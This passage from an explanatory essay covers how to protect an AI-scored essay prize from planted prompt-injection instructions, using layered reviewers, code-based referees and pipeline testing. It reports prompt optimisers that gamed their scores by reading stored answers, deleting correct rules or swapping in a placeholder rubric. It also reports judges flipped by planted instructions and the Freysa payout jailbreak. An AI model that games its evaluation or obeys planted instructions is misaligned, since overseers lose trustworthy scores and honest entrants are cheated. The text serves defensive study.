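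A gain of 42 points in 100 understates the problem. Most entrants who read the rules will earn the 40 points for length, sources and accurate quotation, so the ranking depends mainly on the other 60. If the 20 winners all have at least eight yeses, they score 88 or more. The quotation check would then keep the manipulated essay, at 76, out of the prizes. But an entrant whose essay deserved seven yeses would need only one false yes to reach 88.

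The organisers could reduce the possible gain by letting the evaluator award fewer points. With 70 points from code and 30 from findings, the same seven false yeses would add 21 points instead of 42. But the prize would then depend more on bibliographies than on arguments, which the organisers presumably do not want.

A cap on the score protects the result better when code checks whether it applies. For example, when code counts the sources and caps single-source essays at 50, even a captured evaluator cannot give such an essay a higher score. If the cap applied only when the evaluator reported a serious flaw, a captured evaluator would avoid it by not reporting the flaw.

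### Real quotations that prove nothing

The referee can check whether a quoted passage appears in the essay, but not whether it supports the finding. A captured evaluator could report that the essay presents a serious objection and quote a sentence about the length of the Danube as evidence. The referee would still award six points because the sentence appears in the essay.

An honest evaluator can make a similar mistake. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a model that rated a program library 4 out of 5 although it contained passwords and silently discarded every error. The model's explanation mentioned the code that discarded the errors but mistakenly praised it as defensive.

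Entrants can also write passages for the evaluator to quote. In another of Wahi's cases, an optimiser (a language model that rewrites a system's instructions to raise its score) found which terms a judge favoured and made the system use them in every explanation. The explanations' pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no better at finding defects. An entrant who guesses the prize's criteria could likewise call a trivial objection "a serious objection".

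Code can catch some misuse of evidence, for example by refusing to count the same passage for more than two criteria, but it can't judge whether a passage is relevant to a criterion. RULERS classifies its criteria by the evidence they need, from a single sentence to the whole document. For criteria that a short quotation can't prove, it lowers its confidence or marks the essay for human review.

For the rest, staff can check ten quotations in each of the top 50 essays, where errors matter most. At 15 seconds per quotation, this takes about two hours. The Danube sentence would be easy to spot beside the criterion it is supposed to support. A well-written but trivial objection would take more thought, and the reader might need the surrounding paragraphs.

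### Letting code overrule a model

Wahi's examples come from several months of running systems that improved their own prompts. The systems reviewed contracts, checked legal compliance and rated program code. Wahi recorded eleven ways their scores were misleading. Some agents with access to files found stored copies of the correct answers and scored 100% on a set of 47 contract cases. Without file access, the same system scored 68.1%. In another case, a contract without required tax clauses was mislabelled as acceptable in the data, and the optimiser deleted the correct tax rules from the prompt to match the label.

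Wahi's answer is an architecture called PROCTOR, which separates the people's usual roles of author, reviewer and manager among several components. One model diagnoses what went wrong, a second drafts a change to the prompt, and a third, the Teacher, grades the draft. None of them can apply it. A coordinating agent may do so only if

M = 1 and T = 1

where M is 1 if the change passes all the mechanical checks and T is 1 if the Teacher approves it. The system then runs with the new prompt and keeps the change only if its pass rate has not fallen.

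Under this rule, the Teacher can reject a change that passed the mechanical checks, but its approval cannot override a failed check. The essay prize's referee likewise withholds points for an invented quotation, however convincing the evaluator's reason is.

An early prototype shows why the mechanical checks matter. The optimiser replaced the whole rubric of a code-rating judge with a placeholder, so the judge returned text without any of the expected scores. The program entered a 3 for every score without reporting an error. Human ratings clustered closer to 3 than the judge's original ratings had, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points. The program therefore selected the broken prompt as the best, and only a human audit found the mistake. A referee that returned no result when scores were missing would have exposed the mistake immediately.

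The opposite error also occurred. After a prompt change, a system returned correct findings as a list, but the scoring program expected a different structure and crashed. This could lead to a pass rate of zero despite correct answers, which is another reason to keep technical failures separate from low scores.

Wahi also tried to bring the code-rating judge's scores closer to reference ratings for 54 program directories. Four rounds of stricter definitions, verification steps and written caps did not improve the share of exact matches. In the sixth round, Wahi changed only the output order, so that the judge gave its reasons before its scores. Exact matches rose from 42.6% to 51.9%, and the average error fell from 0.72 to 0.57.

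The rise is less impressive than it looks. It was five directories out of 54 compared with the worst of the earlier rounds, and only three compared with the original prompt. People had rated only 15 of the 54, and a model calibrated on those ratings rated the rest. Singh also points out that the order of the visible fields doesn't show when a reasoning model reaches its decision. But asking for reasons first takes almost no extra work, so the essay prize's contract puts them first.

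Over about 50 rounds of optimisation on ten sets of cases, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals:

| Cause | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The change told the system to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The change added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| The system passed a test that no honest system could pass | 1 |

The six changes in the first row had passed the mechanical checks, and the Teacher had approved them, but one cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Running the changed system revealed problems that the mechanical checks and the Teacher had missed. The essay prize has no equivalent test, because nobody can run an essay to see whether its argument works.

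The total of 13 also somewhat overstates how well the mechanical checks performed. It includes the placeholder prompt, which the program had originally selected as the winner. The two rejections for too many examples occurred because the optimiser's instructions allowed three examples per change, but the checks allowed only one.

The same mismatch could easily occur in the prize. If the evaluator's prompt allowed quotations of up to 60 words and the referee accepted only 40, the referee would reject good findings with longer quotations. The programmer can prevent this by storing each limit once and using it for both the prompt and the referee.

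Wahi's study has a single author and uses one family of models on internal systems that other researchers cannot inspect. Most of the sets had fewer than 20 cases, and the figures come from single runs. The study did not compare the systems with and without the checks, so the 13 interventions do not show how much the checks improved the results.

The opponent was also an optimiser rather than a hostile user. An optimiser receives its score after every attempt and can exploit small weaknesses that an essay writer with one resubmission would never find. But a hostile entrant may know that the referee checks quotations and choose them accordingly. The study is good evidence that errors in scoring programs matter, but it provides little evidence of how often a planted instruction would succeed.

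### A rule screen compared with model judges

In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) tested planted instructions more directly. Their system checks plans for editing the human genome, then allows each plan, flags it for review or refuses it. It ignores the free text around the plan and applies rules to structured fields, such as the type of edit and its location in the genome.

They compared these rules with language models acting as judges. Planted instructions made two open-weight models, Llama-4-Maverick and Qwen3-next-80b, switch from blocking a plan to allowing it. Each model switched in three of six trials with one form of attack and five of six with another. A frontier model did not change its verdict in any of 22 trials, so not all models share this weakness. The rule screen never changed its verdict either.

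Ali and colleagues caution that the rule screen's result follows from its design. If a program discards the free text before applying its rules, changing that text cannot change the verdict. The test confirmed that they had programmed this correctly. It did not show that the whole system was secure, because another component has to turn a user's request into structured fields, and they did not test whether an attacker could manipulate that component.

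In the essay prize, the evaluator is that component, and it is open to planted instructions.

Rules do offer another advantage, which is that programmers can sometimes prove how they behave. BioFirewall combines separate risk estimates with the formula

risk = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × …

Two risks of 0.3 and 0.5 give a combined risk of 0.65. Because each factor lies between 0 and 1, adding another sign of danger can never lower the result. Similarly, another confirmed yes can never lower a mark from the prize's referee. Testing could not prove the same about a language model's overall score.

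There are also tasks that a general language model can't do reliably. Ali and colleagues gave three Claude models 844 protein sequences, including 482 safe stand-ins for toxins. Claude Haiku 4.5 allowed all 482, while Claude Opus 4.8 declined to assess most of them. If each refusal counts as a warning, Opus caught 83% of the stand-ins, with false alarms on 8% of the harmless sequences. A specialised classifier, which is not part of the released screen, caught 98.8% at the same false-alarm rate. That classifier was a trained model rather than a set of rules, so the comparison supports choosing a suitable tool for each task, but not using rules for everything.

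### Correct answers in the wrong form

Rules can also be so rigid that they reject correct answers. The best evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers use programs to check answers while they train language models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such checkers and their errors. It cites *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) for the finding that at least 99% of the mathematical answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct. But the checkers accepted only 86 to 93% of all correct mathematical answers, and only 35 to 58% of correct answers to general science questions.

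Often the checker expected a different form of the same answer:

| Expected answer | Rejected answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 448/15625 | 0.028672 | Fraction or decimal |
| f(x) = 2 x | f(x)=2x | Spacing |
| (−∞, −3) ∪ (3, +∞) | (−∞, −3) ∪ (3, ∞) | A plus sign before infinity |

The first example comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), and the other two from *TinyV* (2025). Gupta and Joshi report an audit of about 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% turned out to be correct.

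Model judges tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers. In the study with the fraction example, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 of 500 answers and wrongly accepted none, while a model judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) likewise found that OpenAI's o3 gave credit for incomplete sets of solutions, while a strict checker rejected a correct formula because it was inside a box.

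Measuring a checker against a model's judgments can exaggerate the checker's errors. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. Some of the rejected answers may have been wrong, since Gemini can accept incorrect answers. The disagreement was greatest for lists and ordinary text, which have many acceptable forms.

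The prize's quotation check has the same problem. The evaluator may change curly quotation marks to straight ones, join a word that the essay splits across two lines, or replace a few words with an ellipsis. If the check wrongly rejected one genuine quotation in 50, an honest essay with seven yeses would have a 13% chance of losing at least six points. If all 9,702 honest essays that reach the evaluator had seven yeses, about 1,280 would lose points this way.

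The referee should therefore convert the essay and the quotation to the same form before comparing them. For example, it should ignore line breaks and treat all kinds of quotation mark as the same. Such details can change the result substantially. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correctly rewritten answers.

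Accepting approximate matches is riskier. One of those configurations accepted answers that were wrong by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Wahi's systems accepted a quotation if the words it shared with the reference passage made up at least half of all the distinct words in the two. No single threshold prevents both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances. This one rejected some good quotations that left out standard phrases, but it would also accept "the dam did reduce flooding" as a quotation of "the dam did not reduce flooding", because the two share five of their six distinct words.

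In the essay prize, staff can check the quotations that fail. A second language model could also recheck them, just as *TinyV* uses a small model to reconsider rejected mathematical answers, but the quotations may contain the entrant's instructions, which would expose that model to the same attack as the evaluator. If many quotations from one essay fail, the likely cause is either invented findings or a badly converted file, and a person can usually tell which.

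### Cases no rule foresaw

How well a rule works depends on how well its author anticipated the cases it would apply to. The essay prize's 50-point cap on entries with fewer than two sources makes sense for most research essays, but it would also apply to an excellent first-hand account of a flood. Even if the evaluator judged that the account needed no sources, it could not remove the cap.

If the evaluator had that power, anyone who took control of the evaluator would have it too. The organisers should instead let the referee return "no result" for entries that clearly fall outside the rules, or let entrants declare that they are submitting a personal account. Either way, a person has to decide how to mark the essay.

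Rules can miss bad work as well as reject good work. Wahi's check for instructions to read files or run commands detects only the phrases on its list. Gupta and Joshi report a test in which models had to find a logical rule, but the checker tested only the answers the rule should produce. On up to 74% of hard tasks, one model listed the answers without finding the rule. An entrant can similarly add five irrelevant books to a bibliography and cite each once, which earns the essay 20 points without a planted instruction.

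It is also hard to know in advance how often a rule will reject legitimate work. BioFirewall refused none of 288 legitimate plans. When a test finds no errors in n independent cases, the true error rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at the usual 95% confidence level. For 288 cases, that is 1.03%. But 280 of the plans were copies of one template with different gene names, and the other eight came from two more templates. Ali and colleagues therefore also give the result for three independent cases, which is 63.2%. The prize's organisers would likewise learn very little from testing the referee on hundreds of similar essays.

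If the program has stored the findings and the essays, the organisers can correct a bad rule and apply the new one to all 9,712 entries without calling the evaluator again. They should apply it to everyone, because changing the rule only for the entrant who complained would leave others with the same problem at a disadvantage.

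## Working out what the layers achieve together

A planted instruction earns undeserved points only if it gets past every stage. The reviewer has to miss it, the evaluator has to obey it, and the referee has to accept the false findings. The chance of all three is

P(reviewer misses) × P(evaluator obeys, given that the reviewer missed) × P(referee accepts, given both)

For simplicity, this calculation assumes that the referee accepts everything, although its checks and caps limit how many points a false finding can add. That leaves two factors. The second is the rate at which the evaluator obeys the instructions that the reviewer missed. It is easy to confuse with the rate for all planted instructions, which is what a test of the evaluator alone measures.

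In the essay prize, the reviewer misses 10 of the 100 manipulated essays. Suppose that a test on all 100 shows the evaluator obeying 30. If it obeys the same share of the ten that reach it, three attacks succeed. But those ten may be the subtlest of the 100, and the evaluator may obey 80% of them, so that eight succeed. The test of the evaluator alone would look the same in both cases:

| | Obeyed among the 10 missed | Obeyed among the 90 caught | Obeyed in total | Attacks that succeed |
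|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses unrelated | 3 | 27 | 30 | 3 |
| Misses go together | 8 | 22 | 30 | 8 |

Multiplying 10% by 30% is valid only if the two failures are independent, meaning that knowing whether one happened does not change the probability of the other. Without that assumption, the organisers can conclude from the two rates only that between zero and ten attacks will succeed.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that receive the same input. If the layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the attacks, the share that both miss is

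p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent. With rates of 0.1 and 0.3, a correlation of 0.36 is enough to raise the successful attacks from three to eight. The correlation can't go above 0.51 at these rates, and at that point all ten succeed. A figure that looks moderate can therefore do most of the possible damage.

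The correlation could also be zero or negative, since a disguise that hides an instruction from the reviewer might make it less effective on the evaluator. In a test reported in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), attacks that two widely used kinds of detector had missed succeeded against two target models 39 to 44% of the time, compared with 37 to 46% for attacks that the detectors had caught. Multiplying the separate rates would have given roughly the right share of attacks that both evade the detector and succeed against the model, but it would not do so for an attacker who chooses wording because it gets past both components.

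### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced the same question with N-version programming, long before language models. In this method, several people write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same input, and the system takes the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared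 the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, roughly ten times as often, and eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

Copying is unlikely to explain the shared faults, because all those the researchers examined occurred at both universities. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can give the wrong result when a computer rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working alone make mistakes in the same places.

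The experiment covered one small program, and supporters of N-version programming disputed it so strongly that the two researchers published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had claimed only that the method may be less reliable than independence would predict, not that it was useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton, who found that several versions can still bring useful gains when their failures are related. Similarly, if the evaluator in the essay prize obeys eight of the ten instructions that the reviewer missed, it still adds some protection by resisting the other two.

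### Why language models make the same mistakes

Language models may have more in common than those students did. Developers train them on much of the same public text, and some build new models from the same older one.

The largest measurement comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. This happened 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choice would have given 33%, and 42% of the time on the second, where random choice would have given 13%.

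Two models agreed on wrong answers more often if they came from the same company, used the same base architecture or were of similar size. Agreement was also higher between more accurate models, even when they had different developers and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Upgrading both the reviewer and the evaluator may therefore reduce the errors each makes, but the two could share a larger proportion of the errors that remain.

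These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The correlation in the formula above depends instead on how often both are wrong about the same question. If reviewers can only flag or pass an essay, the percentage is always 100, because two reviewers that are both wrong about an essay must have given the same answer.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between models' errors. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Two reviewers with that correlation, each missing 10% of planted instructions, would both miss 4.5% of them, rather than the 1% expected if their errors were independent.

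These results suggest that choosing the two models from different companies helps only a little. The average correlation was only about 0.05 higher within a family than between families, and the most strongly correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

An attacker can make the correlation much worse. Suppose that 3% of the planted instructions people might write would get past both the reviewer and the evaluator. An entrant who writes one and submits it untested has a 3% chance of success. An entrant who can test hundreds of versions on similar models at home will submit one that worked there. The 3% figure doesn't apply to that submission, because it describes an ordinary mixture of attempts. The chance of success then depends mainly on how closely the entrant's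 models resemble the organisers'.

### Mixing rules with models

Components that work in different ways are more likely to miss things independently. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) compared a set of 174 text patterns with four language models, using actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. The checks were meant to block 560 of the 1,119 actions.

| Pair | Missed separately | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
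|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the language model shared almost exactly as many misses as expected from multiplying their separate miss rates. The two language models shared nearly five times as many misses as expected, although each was more accurate than the rules.

The same difference matters for the ten essays that the prize's reviewer misses. The rules and the classifier passed five of them, and the language model at the end of the cascade cleared the other five. The second five are more worrying because they have already got past one language model and are about to reach another.

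Yang also shows that a layer's own accuracy is a poor guide to what it adds. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's miss rate by about a fifth, but they caught nothing that any combination of three models had let through. An operator comparing two products should therefore ask which attacks each one catches that the existing layers miss.

Nobody in this study was trying to get past the checks. Checks need to be accurate as well as independent. In one of the three collections, which came from areas the rules had not been written for, the rules missed 52.9% of the actions that should have been blocked.

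Even filters of different kinds can miss the same attacks. In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) tested a perplexity filter, a search for suspicious phrases and a trained classifier on attacks against evaluators. The table gives the share of attacks that went undetected. The product column gives the share that all three would miss if their misses were independent.

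| Attack | Perplexity | Phrases | Classifier | Product | All three, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 45.3% | 32.1% | 39.8% | 5.8% | 18.5% |
| Improved by automated search | 58.4% | 63.7% | 67.5% | 25.1% | 42.1% |

For the four types of attack in the study, the combined filters missed 1.7 to 3.2 times as many attacks as multiplying their individual miss rates would give. They still missed fewer than the best single filter for every type.

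In his doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) repeats the figures in the last row but labels them attack success rates. In the original paper, they are the share of attacks that the filters failed to detect. An undetected attack may still fail to change the evaluator's judgement, so the 42.1% is not comparable with the success rates he lists beside it for committees of models.

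### Committees and majority votes

Another way to use several models is a committee, in which each model judges the submission and the program takes the majority verdict or the middle score. The usual argument for it is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If voters decide independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy rises towards certainty as more voters join.

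If three independent voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time, and with nine such voters it is right 90% of the time. The effect reverses when each voter is right less than half the time. If three voters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time.

Kohli's nine models would have reached about 94% accuracy if they had voted independently. They actually reached 72.0%, and the best single model reached 71.8%. On two similar tasks, the best model beat the committee by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli expresses the loss as a number of effective votes:

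n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Nine voters with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. Adding any number of voters at that correlation keeps the equivalent number below 2.6.

Agreement between the models was weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would have been if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected under independence. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of these errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the committee's accuracy by 1.3 points, so an extra voter could also make the committee less accurate.

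Results from a legal test support the same conclusion. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but an operator could not tell from the vote which one. The operator would also need questions with known answers to find out which model is best.

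Committees look more useful in Maloyan's thesis, which tests them against deliberate attacks. The strongest attack succeeded 39.4% of the time against a committee of three models, 26.8% against five and 19.3% against seven. These figures come from Maloyan's own tests of an attack and a defence that he developed.

The thesis measures the seven-model committee's improvement from a baseline of 73.8%, the attack's success rate against Gemma-3-4B, which was the most vulnerable of the five models tested individually. The attack succeeded 42.9% of the time against Claude 3 Opus, the most resistant. For an operator who would otherwise use the best available model, the committee would therefore lower the success rate by about 24 percentage points, not 55. Neither the thesis nor the earlier paper names the seven models on the committee.

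Maloyan points out that Condorcet's theorem does not explain his result, because the attack succeeded against several of his models more than half the time. He suggests instead that an attack designed for one model only partly works on others, so the other models can outvote the one it fools. This would also explain why his committees did so much better than Kohli's. A hard question is hard for every model, but wording that exploits one model's weakness may not affect another. The advantage would shrink if the attacker designed the wording for the whole committee.

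Having several evaluators vote can make an evaluation more resistant to ordinary attacks but slightly less resistant to the attacks that reach it. Suppose the essay prize used three evaluators that vote on each finding, and each responded to planted instructions independently of the others. If each obeyed 30% of planted instructions, a majority would obey 22%. But if each obeyed 80% of the ten subtle ones that get past the reviewer, a majority would obey 90%, so about nine attacks would succeed, compared with eight for a single evaluator.

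The organisers could instead count a yes only if all three evaluators agree. About five of the ten attacks would then succeed. But if each evaluator recognises 95% of the yeses that an honest essay deserves, all three would agree on only 86% of them. An honest essay with seven deserved yeses would lose six points on average, compared with about two under a single evaluator.

### False alarms add up

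The same trade-off appears whenever an entry has to pass several gates. An attack succeeds only if every gate misses it, but an honest entry fails if any one of them rejects it. If each of n gates wrongly rejects a share f of honest entries, and does so independently, the share that at least one gate rejects is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Three gates that each reject 2% of honest entries together reject 5.9%. In the essay prize, they would reject 582 honest entrants, compared with 198 for a single gate. Staff would need over 48 hours to read those 582 entrants' essays at five minutes per essay.

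Correlation between the gates reduces this figure. If all three rejected the same people, the total would stay at 198, and if no two ever rejected the same person, it would be 594. Assuming independence therefore gives close to the worst case for false alarms, but it usually underestimates misses.

These formulas also assume that each gate behaves the same way in the pipeline as it did on its own. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around older open-weight models and estimated from separate tests that the combination would refuse 60% of a set of harmless prompts. The assembled system refused 83%, possibly because some safeguards changed the prompt the next one received. The prompts were meant to test for wrongful refusals, so ordinary users would probably get fewer refusals.

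A fair comparison between one layer and two has to hold the false alarm rate constant. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested two monitors that each flagged 1% of harmless requests. Together they flagged 1.8%, and missed 108 of the 344 requests they should have caught. When the researchers made both less sensitive, so that the pair flagged no more than 1% of harmless requests, it missed 163. Part of the second monitor's apparent benefit had therefore come from the higher false alarm rate.

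The prize's cascade follows the opposite rule, flagging an essay only if the simpler checks and the language model both mark it as suspicious. This reduces false alarms from 10% to 2% but raises misses from five essays to ten. The organisers can therefore lower misses by letting either component reject an essay, or lower false alarms by requiring both to agree.

When false alarms do overlap, they affect fewer people, but affect those people repeatedly. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms deciding independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. Similarly, if one model wrongly flags an entrant because of an unusual style, the next may do the same, which is another reason to have a person decide appeals.

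### Repeated attempts

All the figures so far describe a single attempt. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the 3% success rate per attempt from the beginning of this section, an attacker has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and a 95% chance in 100. To keep the chance over 20 attempts below 5%, the organisers would have to cut the rate per attempt to about 0.25%. Limiting the number of attempts is far easier. If each entrant may resubmit once, making two attempts in total, the chance is 5.9%.

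Real attempts are seldom independent. Resending the same text usually adds little to the chance of success, which helps the organisers, but an attacker who learns from each refusal does better than the formula predicts. An entrant can also get round a limit on attempts by entering under several names, so the limit needs some check on who is entering.

A contest called Freysa showed that someone can get past a language model's defences after many attempts. In the contest, which opened on 22 November 2024, a model guarded a pool of money and had a tool that could pay it out. Anyone could pay a fee to message the model, and whoever got it to transfer the money would keep it. According to Willison (2024), in *0xfreysa/agent*, 195 people sent 482 messages before one of them won about $45,000.

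One success in 482 is a rate of about 0.2%. The model withstood the first 481 messages, but this did not show that it was safe. Even if those messages had been independent random tests, the true success rate could still have been as high as 0.6% at the usual 95% confidence level. Nor were the messages random, since the system's instructions and source code were public and participants could study them before paying.

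The fee rose with every message and reached $444.36 by the end. That discourages idle attempts, but someone hoping to win $45,000 would break even at that price with a 1% chance of success. The essay prize could also charge for resubmissions, but a fee high enough to deter a determined cheat would also keep out honest entrants with little money.

One successful message could trigger the transfer of the whole prize because the model that read the messages could also pay it out. The essay prize's isolated evaluator cannot make payments.

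### When another layer does harm

Adding a layer that can only reject entries cannot increase the number of successful attacks if everything else stays the same, because the entries that pass with it are a subset of those that would have passed without it. Even a component that rejected essays at random would stop some attacks, though it would also reject honest entries. The number of additional attacks a layer stops depends on how strongly its failures correlate with those of the other layers.

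This guarantee no longer holds once the layer does anything besides reject. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a safeguard that alters a prompt changes what the next safeguard receives. In the essay prize, a cleaning program that ran after the reviewer would do this, as would a reviewer that added an explanation to the evaluator's prompt.

An extra voter in a committee also does more than reject essays, because its vote can turn a correct majority into a wrong one. A component that can approve an essay rejected by an earlier stage can likewise reverse a correct decision. It may be worth having to reduce false alarms, as in the cascade, but the system would have stopped every attack it wrongly approves.

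People can also cancel the benefit of a new layer by relaxing other checks. Suppose the prize had no reviewer and the evaluator obeyed 30 of the 100 planted instructions, but staff read the leading essays and caught 27 of those 30. Three attacks would succeed. Now suppose the organisers bought a reviewer that caught 90 of the 100 attacks, as promised, and stopped reading the essays because the screening looked good. If the evaluator obeyed 80% of the ten instructions the reviewer missed, eight attacks would succeed instead of three.

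The staff who check flagged essays can undo some of the reviewer's work too. Yang's results depended heavily on whether an action that was referred to a person counted as stopped, and changing that definition reversed five conclusions. In the prize, the 90 essays the reviewer catches are only on hold until someone reads them. If staff wrongly cleared one in ten, nine more planted instructions would reach the evaluator, almost as many as the reviewer misses.

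## Testing the pipeline and watching it in use

The essay prize's miss and false alarm rates have so far been assumptions. Before the contest opens, the organisers should measure them on essays whose correct outcome they already know. They can take honest essays from earlier years and plant instructions in copies of some of them. It makes sense to test each component separately first, because faults are harder to trace once everything runs together.

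| Test | What the organisers run | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | Manipulated essays, ordinary honest essays, and honest essays that look suspicious | Misses, false alarms in each honest group, delay |
| Evaluator alone | The same essays with and without a planted instruction | Change in score, agreement with human markers, variation between runs, delay |
| Referee alone | Replies written by hand, some correct and some faulty | Wrong totals, faulty replies accepted, good quotations rejected |
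| Whole pipeline | All the test essays, from upload to result | Attacks that raise a score, honest entries held or marked down, total delay |
| One component off | The same essays again | Change in each of the pipeline's figures |
| One component broken | A few essays for each kind of fault | Results released during the fault, time until staff hear of it |

### Each component alone

If an evaluator resists most planted instructions, testing only the complete pipeline can hide a poor detector. The organisers would see few successful attacks and might credit the detector for the evaluator's resistance. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) therefore tested detectors on their own and counted an attack as successful if the detector let it through.

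One detector scored above 0.98 out of 1 on test examples from the same sources as its training data. The score, F1, combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. But the detector raised false alarms on about a third of honest prompts about security topics, which came from public collections and resembled attacks.

Moving the threshold did not solve this. None of Shire and Kim's three detectors could reach an F1 of 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of those honest prompts. Training on extra honest look-alikes nearly eliminated false alarms on similar look-alikes, but many remained on the outside prompts. The prize's organisers should therefore take their suspicious-looking honest essays from a different source than the reviewer's training examples. They should also report the results for those essays separately, since results on deliberately difficult essays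 don't predict the false alarm rate for ordinary ones.

Al Masoud and colleagues list four things to check in the evaluator: agreement with human judgements, consistency between runs, bias, and robustness when the input changes. The organisers can test robustness by scoring two copies of an essay that differ only in the planted instruction. It is better to record how many scores rise and by how much than to rely on the average change, which can be misleading. If eight of 100 manipulated essays gain 42 points and the rest gain nothing, the average gain is only 3.4 points, although those eight entrants may have won a prize.

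Some scores will also change between runs even when the essay stays the same. The evaluator should mark a sample of unchanged essays several times to show the organisers how much variation is normal. If those scores often move by six points, a six-point rise after someone plants an instruction is weak evidence that the instruction worked.

The referee is easier to test because the same input always gives the same output. One test case for each rule and one on either side of each limit will find most mistakes. For the length rule, that means essays of 1,499, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,501 words.

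### The whole pipeline, with parts switched off

A test of the whole pipeline has to start with the uploaded file. Otherwise it could miss a fault between two components, such as a program that sends the reviewer the cleaned text but gives the evaluator the original PDF.

Testing the whole pipeline takes more manipulated essays than testing its components. If the organisers send in 100 and the reviewer catches 90, only ten reach the evaluator. If the evaluator obeys eight of those, the 95% confidence interval for the true share it obeys runs from about 44% to 97%. Starting with 1,000 essays would leave about 100 for the evaluator and give a much more precise estimate. This need not cost much, since the evaluator reads only the essays that the reviewer passes.

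The organisers can then switch off one component at a time, in a test copy of the system, and run the same essays again. With the figures used earlier for the essay prize, the results might look like this:

| Pipeline | Attacks that succeed, of 100 | Points gained by each | Honest entries held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8 | 18 | 198 |
| Without the reviewer | 30 | 18 | 0 |
| Without the quotation check | 8 | 42 | 198 |

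The reviewer caught 90 attacks, but the evaluator would have resisted 68 of them, so removing the reviewer adds only 22 successful attacks. To prevent those 22, the organisers hold 198 honest entries and spend 24 hours reading flagged essays. They may still think this worthwhile, but a test of the reviewer alone would have greatly overstated its benefit by counting all 90 attacks.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) applies this kind of test to a defence for AI agents. Two layers check each proposed action without a language model, and a third uses a language model to judge the cases they leave open. The researchers ran the first two layers without the model, then the model by itself. In the complete system the model handles only 3.1% of decisions, so its accuracy on all decisions is a poor measure of what it adds. The researchers also warn that its results come from a favourable, tuned setting.

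### Breaking each component on purpose

The next tests check that the pipeline fails closed. The organisers can make the reviewer time out, return an unknown word or call a model that doesn't exist. They can also cut the evaluator's reply in half, remove a field from it or make the referee crash. In every case the program should hold the entry, alert someone and release no results.

Empty text needs its own test. If the program that extracts text from a PDF fails and returns nothing, the reviewer will correctly report that the text it received is "clean". The pipeline should treat an empty extraction as a failure.

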